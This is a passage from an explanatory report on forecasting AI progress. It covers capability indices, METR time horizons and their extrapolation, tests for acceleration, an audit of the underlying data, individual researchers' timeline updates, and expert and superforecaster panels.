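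Capability, difficulty and slope can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the values that came closest to reproducing the scores, with a small penalty on extreme values, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The researchers set both by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calculates its own version.

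The fit does not use release dates, so the equation does not force progress to look steady. The best models' scores still rose in close to a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At this rate, another improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take 1.9 years (1.6 to 2.3 years across the interval). Ho and colleagues extended the line to October 2028 and got a score of about 4.4.

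They also ran a backtest, extending the trend from the start of September 2024, and the forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They chose that date to be as unfavourable as possible, because OpenAI was about to release the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. A small error despite this change is encouraging, but it comes from one test over one year, run with hindsight.

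The average rate may also hide a change of pace. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Three years of growth from GPT-5's level would lead to 3.7 at the slower rate and 4.7 at the faster one. The bend alone is weak evidence of acceleration, because their procedure detected acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

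A single number cannot describe every ability. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The benchmark collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so the index could rise quickly if companies concentrated on those subjects, even if other abilities lagged.

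Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. The equal steps in the index come from the S-shaped curve the researchers assumed. This matters little for a forecast of next year's index, but it matters a lot if someone takes the straight line as proof that AI is improving at a constant pace, or converts a future score into a date for some real-world ability.

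### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, chose to measure task length in human working time, a unit people already understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four attempts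 per task. For 29% of tasks, METR has no valid human times and uses an expert's figure instead.

METR then runs the AI on each task, currently six times, and checks the results for cheating. The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

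*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% success. These imply a β of about 0.56. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

These percentages describe a set of tasks better than they describe any single task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who asks it to retry a failed two-hour task will therefore often see it fail again.

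The 80% horizon also provides less independent evidence than it appears to, because it is calculated from the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon. According to a note for METR by one of the metric's main authors, doing better on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. Estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at every length, almost none of them faulty.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better under proper scoring rules. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are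 tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But a growth rate measured while models' horizons were in the flat range probably overstates how fast they were improving on harder tasks, and a forecaster who extends it will get dates that are too early.

### The limits that METR states

A two-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

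The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they are self-contained and a program can check the answers. The human times are those of a newcomer or freelancer, and an employee who already knew the project would be faster. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In one set of paid freelance coding jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a model's success rate and the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours of work.

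Even for software, the estimates are rough. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The metric's author wrote that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

METR has struggled to write hard enough tasks. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its test suite, which raised the number of tasks from about 170 to 228, but it acknowledged that the newest models already failed relatively few of them. Soon afterwards, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

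The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November after adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

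Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Using the software horizon alone to forecast when AI research will be automated therefore assumes that models' judgement will catch up or will not be needed.

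### Extending the line

If the horizon is now H hours and doubles every d months, it will reach T hours in d × log₂(T/H) months. With H set to 40 hours for November 2026, a forecaster could use either the recent doubling time of 3.6 months or the roughly seven months that METR first measured for 2019 to early 2025.

| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
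|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 9.0 | July 2029 | February 2032 |

The gap between the columns grows from seven months in the first row to two and a half years in the last. But if today's true horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, every date moves later by one doubling, which is 3.6 months in one column and seven in the other. So for distant targets, the doubling time matters much more than the exact horizon of any model. Neither column allows for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

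Fortunately, the doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the recent rate, a 10% change would move the forecast date for a horizon of one working year by about two months. The horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remained untested. If METR's most skilled professionals did the hardest tasks, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

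The forecast date also depends on the required reliability. If a job needs 80% success, and the gap between the two horizons stays as wide as it was for GPT-5, reaching any target takes another two and a half doublings. That adds about nine months at the fast rate and 17 at the slow one.

The capability index provides a partial check on the fast column. Ho and colleagues found that this formula converts their scores into METR's horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit):

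horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Growth of 0.55 units a year then multiplies the horizon by 7.6 annually, so it doubles about every four months. Ho and colleagues' extrapolated score of 4.4 for October 2028 converts to about 1,900 hours, close to the working year that the table gives for July 2028. They report a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, but that figure does not follow from their formula whether a week means 40 hours or 168. An error of 0.1 in the score changes the converted horizon by about 45%. They also fitted the conversion to METR's data, so it is not independent of METR.

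Forecasters have had little to guide their choice between the long-run and recent rates. Kwa and colleagues' long-run trend put the one-month horizon at 2030, but from November 2026 even the slow column reaches it in early 2028. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, made a forecast for the end of the year, starting from a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster rate was real, and put her 80th percentile at 40. Ten months later the best models were at about 40 hours, though on a different set of tasks.

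A much larger correction may apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google had released about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if OpenAI's internal horizon grew at the recent rate of METR's, real work would trail the benchmark by 18 months. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing far more slowly. In that case the lag keeps lengthening, and no fixed correction would stay accurate.

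The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam used horizons converted imprecisely from the index, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even if the ratio were off by several-fold, a large gap would remain. Reading "a working year by July 2028" as a date for replacing employees ignores this gap.

### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tried to settle which growth rate to use by testing how well different curves forecast four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A straight line in the logarithm of the horizon means that the horizon has a constant doubling time.

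The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were made of straight lines: a single line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five steepened over time, ranging from a curve that sped up only slightly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

A curve with more adjustable parts nearly always fits old data better, so Epoch tested each curve on data not used to fit it. It did this through a series of small backtests, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. The researchers fitted every curve to the early models only, forecast the later models' scores, and recorded the errors. Then they added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. They had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their errors over the first six months of each forecast.

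The ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line from 2023 onward. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the single straight line did best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

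For a target one or two doublings away, this favours the fast column of the table over the slow one. METR's figure of 3.6 months, measured after Epoch's test, also favours the fast column. The test is much less useful for the lower rows. On each measure, several of the steepening curves forecast about as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a growth rate. Curves that agree over six months can differ by years in when they reach a working year, and cross-validation on so short a record cannot show which curve is right.

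Like most backtests, this one benefited from hindsight. In early 2024 nobody would have thought of drawing separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, because reasoning models had not been released. A forecaster today faces the same difficulty with whatever comes after them.

The three measures that accelerated are all about programming or mathematics, or depend heavily on them. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind the recent gains. Epoch warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much, and METR's later results on judgement are consistent with this.

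### An audit of the record behind the curves

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 systems and public evidence up to 12 August 2026.

Only seven of the 62 had both an estimate of their training compute and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, often keep their compute secret, and Costa had no figure for any closed model released in 2026. All 35 models with downloadable weights had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. An estimate of how much slower growth in computing power would delay a given horizon therefore has to rest on seven systems, which were released close together and not chosen to be representative. Most trend lines avoid the problem by plotting ability against time. Forecasting a date from such a line assumes that spending will keep growing, and chips and algorithms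 will keep improving, at the pace of the years used to draw it.

Costa also counted 71 quantitative results in the record, such as benchmark scores and field experiments, and found that 52 of them (73.2%) came from METR's time horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks suit AI systems unusually well, all 52 results would be biased in the same direction. Adding more of them would narrow the confidence interval around a fitted date without making the date more accurate. Some of the concentration arises because Costa picked the audit's systems for a study of compute and capability. Ho and colleagues drew on 38 benchmarks, but forecasts stated in hours of human work depend very heavily on METR.

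The finding with the most direct effect on dates is that one doubling of the horizon on version 1.0 of METR's suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1. Costa compared the seven systems in the audit that had horizons on both versions, using a logarithmic scale on which one unit is one doubling. The line relating the two sets of horizons had a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. The slope would have been 1 if the new version had lengthened every horizon by the same factor.

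So a doubling time of seven months on the old suite becomes 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the AI systems. In the table above, this would bring the slow column's date for a working year forward by almost seven months, from March 2030 to August 2029. Across Costa's interval, the converted doubling time ranges from 5.0 to 6.9 months. If a forecaster joins old horizons to new ones without a conversion, the change in tasks will partly determine whether they see acceleration.

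Seven systems are too few to determine the size of the effect. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change of scale would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. METR changed its tasks again in November, after the audit ended, so the 3.6-month and seven-month doubling times come from different suites. Part of the difference between the table's two columns may therefore come from the tasks.

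## One researcher's judgement, published with its reasons

To get a date for the automation of AI research from a trend in time horizons, somebody has to decide how long a horizon automation would take, and what else it would take. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes these decisions by judgement and publishes his reasons. Since 2025 he has given probabilities for "full automation of AI R&D" (research and development), roughly meaning that AI could advance AI research without human help at least as fast as people do.

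### A longer forecast after GPT-5

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave full automation a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. On 20 August, shortly after the release of GPT-5, he lowered these figures to about 15% and 45% in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Progress had sped up, though less than he had thought plausible, and a single jump with OpenAI's o3 model might explain the faster pace. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

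Anyone can reproduce the arithmetic for the next step. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, and a working month is about 400 times as long, or 8.6 doublings. At 170 days per doubling, reaching a month would take four years. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance to AI reaching this milestone by the start of 2028, which would require the horizon to double every 96 days. He had no trend to extend beyond this point, so he guessed that automating research engineering (building and running the software for AI experiments) would take about two more years, and the rest of AI research another three to 18 months.

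These figures nearly determine the forecast for 2029. Greenblatt thought AI was unlikely to go from the one-month milestone to full automation within a year. If "unlikely" means less than half, this route contributes under 12.5 percentage points of the 15%. The rest has to come from cases where AI passes the milestone during 2028 and reaches full automation within months. The 45% for 2033 has much less support. Steady, fast progress made him trust the trend more, but the lack of a leap lowered his forecast, and he judged the net effect to be a fall of five percentage points.

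A commenter asked whether he was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. His evidence covered more than one model, but the objection seems stronger in hindsight because the next few models reversed the change.

Listing the reasons helped locate a disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the AI 2027 scenario, expected automation sooner. Greenblatt traced part of the difference to their estimates of the chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as he expected before the one-month milestone. Greenblatt put this chance at 10% or 15%, and Kokotajlo put it at about 35%.

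### Milestones for Anthropic's prediction

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. It gave no probability and few intermediate predictions. Greenblatt (2025), in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, put the chance at about 6% and worked out what should happen before then if the company was right.

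He compressed the sequence of events in the AI 2027 scenario to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. The milestones are therefore his reconstruction of Anthropic's view.

| Date | Speed of research engineers with AI | Engineering tasks in the company that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5x | Many months |
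| December 2026 | Work fully automated | Virtually all |

A speed of 1.8x means that AI is as useful to the company as having its engineers work 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt expected December to look like the March row, with a speed of 1.75x and tasks nearly a day long. He based this mostly on METR's trend, which pointed to a horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. He halved METR's horizons to allow for the messier work inside companies.

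The March milestone was nearly met. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in spring 2026 after Anthropic described its Mythos Preview model, Greenblatt guessed that AI was speeding up the company's research engineers by about 1.75x. Half of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is about six hours. Greenblatt's forecast for the end of the year had already come true in the spring.

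The speed-up is a weak measurement, however. Greenblatt called his guess "low confidence, low precision", and he had also set the milestone. Anthropic's figure of 4x came from a staff survey whose questions it did not explain. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

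AI seems to have missed the June milestone for task length. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, without seeing the source code. But the milestone concerned a random sample of a company's engineering tasks, and most of those are harder to check than a copy of an existing program. Under Greenblatt's halving rule, two weeks of company work requires a METR horizon of 160 hours, and the best models were at about 40 hours in November.

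The speed-up gives a different picture. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from a METR investigation that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's spring post has a formula for relating this to the speed of staff:

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

L is the factor by which AI speeds up the company's staff. The formula assumes that two thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs. The exponent is below 1 because faster researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. If L is 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast.

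Working backwards from 1.7 gives an L of about 3.7, between the June and September milestones. But Greenblatt also considered exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which give an L of 2.8 and 11 respectively. The same estimate can put Anthropic just short of the June milestone or far beyond the September one, depending on the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

Direct experiments would help. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants one of two Claude models and asked them to make a training program run faster. Participants using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8x speed-up. The experiment covers one task and compares two AI models, while the milestones compare AI with no AI.

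AI looks unlikely to meet the December milestone. From what it had seen by late September, METR (2026) thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. Neither result is about research engineering alone, but both would be surprising if AI were about to take it over completely.

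### Updates announced in advance

Greenblatt also said that if AI met the June milestones, he would give full automation before May 2027 a 20% chance and bring his median forward to about mid-2029. If progress matched his own expectations, he would move his forecast slightly later.

The rules of probability can require a forecaster to plan a change even in response to news they expect, because their probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Suppose a forecaster at 15% sees a one-in-five chance of a startling year that would raise their forecast to 30%. They must then expect it to fall to about 11% if the year is not startling.

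Progress in 2026 was mostly faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than the Anthropic timeline. He had said only that he would shift towards shorter timelines in this case, so a shift of any size in that direction would have been consistent with what he said.

Where Greenblatt did give figures, readers can check them against each other. He said he would raise his 6% for powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15% if AI met the June milestones. If he gave AI a 10% chance of meeting them, which is generous given his own forecast, those cases would contribute only 1.5 percentage points of the 6%. The other 4.5 would have to come from cases where AI missed the milestones and powerful AI still arrived by early 2027. That is a large share, given that the milestones were meant to show whether the prediction was on track. His explanation might be that a late breakthrough was possible, or that his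 6% gave some weight to the opinions of people with very short timelines. He also said he had thought less about powerful AI than about automated research.

### The gap that was 20 times instead of four

On 6 April 2026 Greenblatt published *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, where SWE stands for software engineering. He had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%. (He also gave 30% for a slightly easier milestone, the point at which a company would do better to dismiss everyone working on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020.)

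His main admission was that he had underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about four times its horizon on METR's tasks. He now thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times.

This is because an AI can write tests for such a task and then keep revising its work until it passes them. A bad decision does little harm, because a failed test exposes it. Greenblatt had known that companies could train AI more easily on checkable tasks, but he had underestimated how much AI would also benefit from checking its own work as it went. He tried this on two projects that he thought would take people between three and 30 years of labour, and the AI completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each. On an AI research task where ideas mattered more, it made a few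 days' to a little over a week's progress.

| Evidence in April 2026 | Direction | Size of its effect on the 2028 probability |
|---|---|---|
| Several new models in a row beat his expectations | Sooner | Not given |
| AI completed very large, checkable software tasks | Sooner | Not given |
| He expected much larger training runs in 2026 | Sooner | Not given |
| Better supporting software improved AI's work on long tasks | Sooner | Not given |
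| AI still showed poor judgement, which was improving slowly | Later | Not given |
| Everything together | Sooner | From about 15% to about 26% |

The evidence does not determine how much Greenblatt should have added in total. A crude estimate can start from the error. A factor of 20 instead of four is 2.3 doublings, or eight to 13 months of progress at the doubling times he cited. His August probabilities rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points a year between 2029 and 2033. Shifting that curve eight to 13 months earlier adds five to eight points, while he added 11. He wrote that most AI research is not of the easily checked kind, which is a reason to add less, but the other evidence is a reason to add more. Someone who accepted every item on his list could reasonably have ended at 20% or 35%.

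Greenblatt wrote that "my views aren't that reflectively stable", and that he had moved towards longer timelines in the previous week just by thinking more. He still defended giving precise figures, because he expected to forecast slightly worse if he had to round to the nearest 5% or 10%. The extra precision could help even if his views are unstable, but it would take many scored forecasts to show that it does.

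### Cotra's corrections

Ajeya Cotra has published a similar record since the biological anchors report, with more questions that resolve within a year. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she scored predictions she had registered in December 2024. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.5 billion against her forecast of $17 billion. She suspected that the survey had given her too low a starting figure. Applying the same growth rate to the higher figure she thought likely would have given about $24 billion.

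By 5 March, Cotra thought her new forecast, a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, was much too low. Of the 19 METR software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. She raised her guess to over 100 hours.

Her correction may have gone too far, so the revised forecast still needs checking. At the time horizon and growth rate reported in November, the best models would end the year at about 52 hours. That is closer to her original 80th percentile of 40 hours than to her revision, although METR has changed its tasks, which makes the comparison less exact.

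In March she kept her January estimate of a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. Other forecasters had told her this was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it felt about right to her again. Because the estimate stayed the same, readers cannot tell how much the fourfold increase in the expected horizon affected it.

### Responsive, but to what?

Greenblatt's forecast clearly responds to evidence. He moved from 25% to 15% and then to 26% in 15 months, and he announced in advance what would bring the date forward. It is harder to show that the forecast responds by the right amount. Each change followed the latest few models, and someone who just grew more hopeful after good releases and less hopeful after disappointing ones would have produced much the same record.

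Forecasters can also be late to admit errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that many of the revised timelines in a later round "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously". Greenblatt and Cotra both underestimated progress in 2026, as did most forecasters according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A forecaster whose errors keep going in the same direction should correct the latest number and also ask whether the method is biased.

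Greenblatt's judgement did not beat the baseline on time horizons, because he had mostly adopted the baseline for 2026. Extending METR's trend gave a time horizon of 16 hours, and the models had passed that well before the end of the year.

In spring 2026, Greenblatt's median for AI matching the value of human AI researchers was early 2031, and Cotra's for a comparable milestone was early 2030. These dates are close for such an uncertain question, but both forecasters rely on much of the same METR data, Greenblatt took his definition of the milestone from Cotra, and she had commented on a draft of his post about Anthropic. They also share an untested assumption about how much longer it takes to automate research once AI can reliably complete month-long software tasks.

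## Panels of experts and superforecasters, and how they scored

Researchers can also put the same questions to hundreds of people, rather than just two forecasters like Greenblatt and Cotra. If some of the questions resolve within a few years, the researchers can score everyone who answered.

### A tournament in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters are people who proved unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament's 172 questions ranged from the cost of hydrogen in 2024 to threats to humanity's survival by 2100. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to argue persuasively.

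The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the AI results surprised nearly everyone. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
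|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Much higher score than expected | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Much higher score than expected | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | Much higher score than expected | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

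On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to one in favour of the experts' view of AI. But if all four in effect test the same thing, how fast language models improve, the evidence is closer to three to one.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts who simply expected technology to advance quickly would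 have done well on AI and badly on hydrogen. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple baselines, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change baseline, and no evidence that it beat the trend baseline.

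The baselines had an advantage because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" would have been badly wrong for MATH. The result is therefore a reason for caution about forecasting in general, but it does not show that a simple rule would have matched the participants on AI.

### Accuracy and the risk of catastrophe

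The institute had hoped that short-run scores would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

One possible reason is that the scores are noisy. Suppose luck accounts for three quarters of the variance in scores on 38 questions. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would then appear as only 0.15, about the smallest that a sample of 169 people can detect. So the finding is better evidence against a strong link than against a modest one.

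The other reason is that short-term questions test only part of what a forecast of extinction risk requires. To forecast a MATH score two years ahead, it helps to know how language models are trained and how quickly benchmarks saturate. The risk of extinction by 2100 also depends on whether people can control very capable systems and how governments respond. None of the 38 questions tested beliefs about that, and thousands more like them would not either, so someone could have predicted every benchmark perfectly and still hold any view of the risk.

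The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the tournament. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but the more likely result, that he does not, would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, which would barely separate the two groups.

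### A panel that answers every month

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. The panel began with about 340 experts (computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer new questions each month and explain their answers in writing. Because the institute sometimes repeats a question, it can see how the same people change their minds.

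It did this in the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, compares the answers with those from the summer before. The question concerned AI's impact on society by 2040, measured on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

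| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

All three groups raised their forecasts on average, and the superforecasters raised theirs nearly twice as much as the experts. But while 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. If everyone had been responding to the same news in the same way, far fewer should have moved down. Some of them may have interpreted the news differently, or just given a different answer to a vague question nine months later.

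The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost at most five times as much as human labour. The institute's headline gives the experts' median date as 2050, but this assumes that such a system arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, experts gave a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065.

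Multiplying by 80% gives a probability of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate, because multiplying the medians of two sets of answers does not give exactly the median of their products. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047. Comparing the headline date with an ordinary median from another survey makes the panel seem several years more optimistic about AI than it is.

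### Forecasts that AI soon caught up with

To get quicker feedback, the institute asked forecasters about METR's time horizons. When the round began, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks into the round and before the survey had closed, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos preview at 3.1 hours, which was already most of the increase both groups had expected by the end of the year.

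The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original long-run rate. Like Greenblatt's forecast for 2026, it did little more than extend a trend, and it underestimated the pace of progress.

Their longer forecast is harder to explain. The median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings. If that takes from the end of 2026 until some time in 2030, each doubling takes between two and a half and just over three years, so progress would have to slow immediately to about a quarter of its earlier pace or less. The superforecasters' median date of 2028 implies a much smaller slowdown. Some experts may have expected obstacles to building more data centres, or chosen a later date because they were unsure. By November the best models' 50% horizon was about 40 hours. If their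 80% horizon was shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's, it was already about seven hours.

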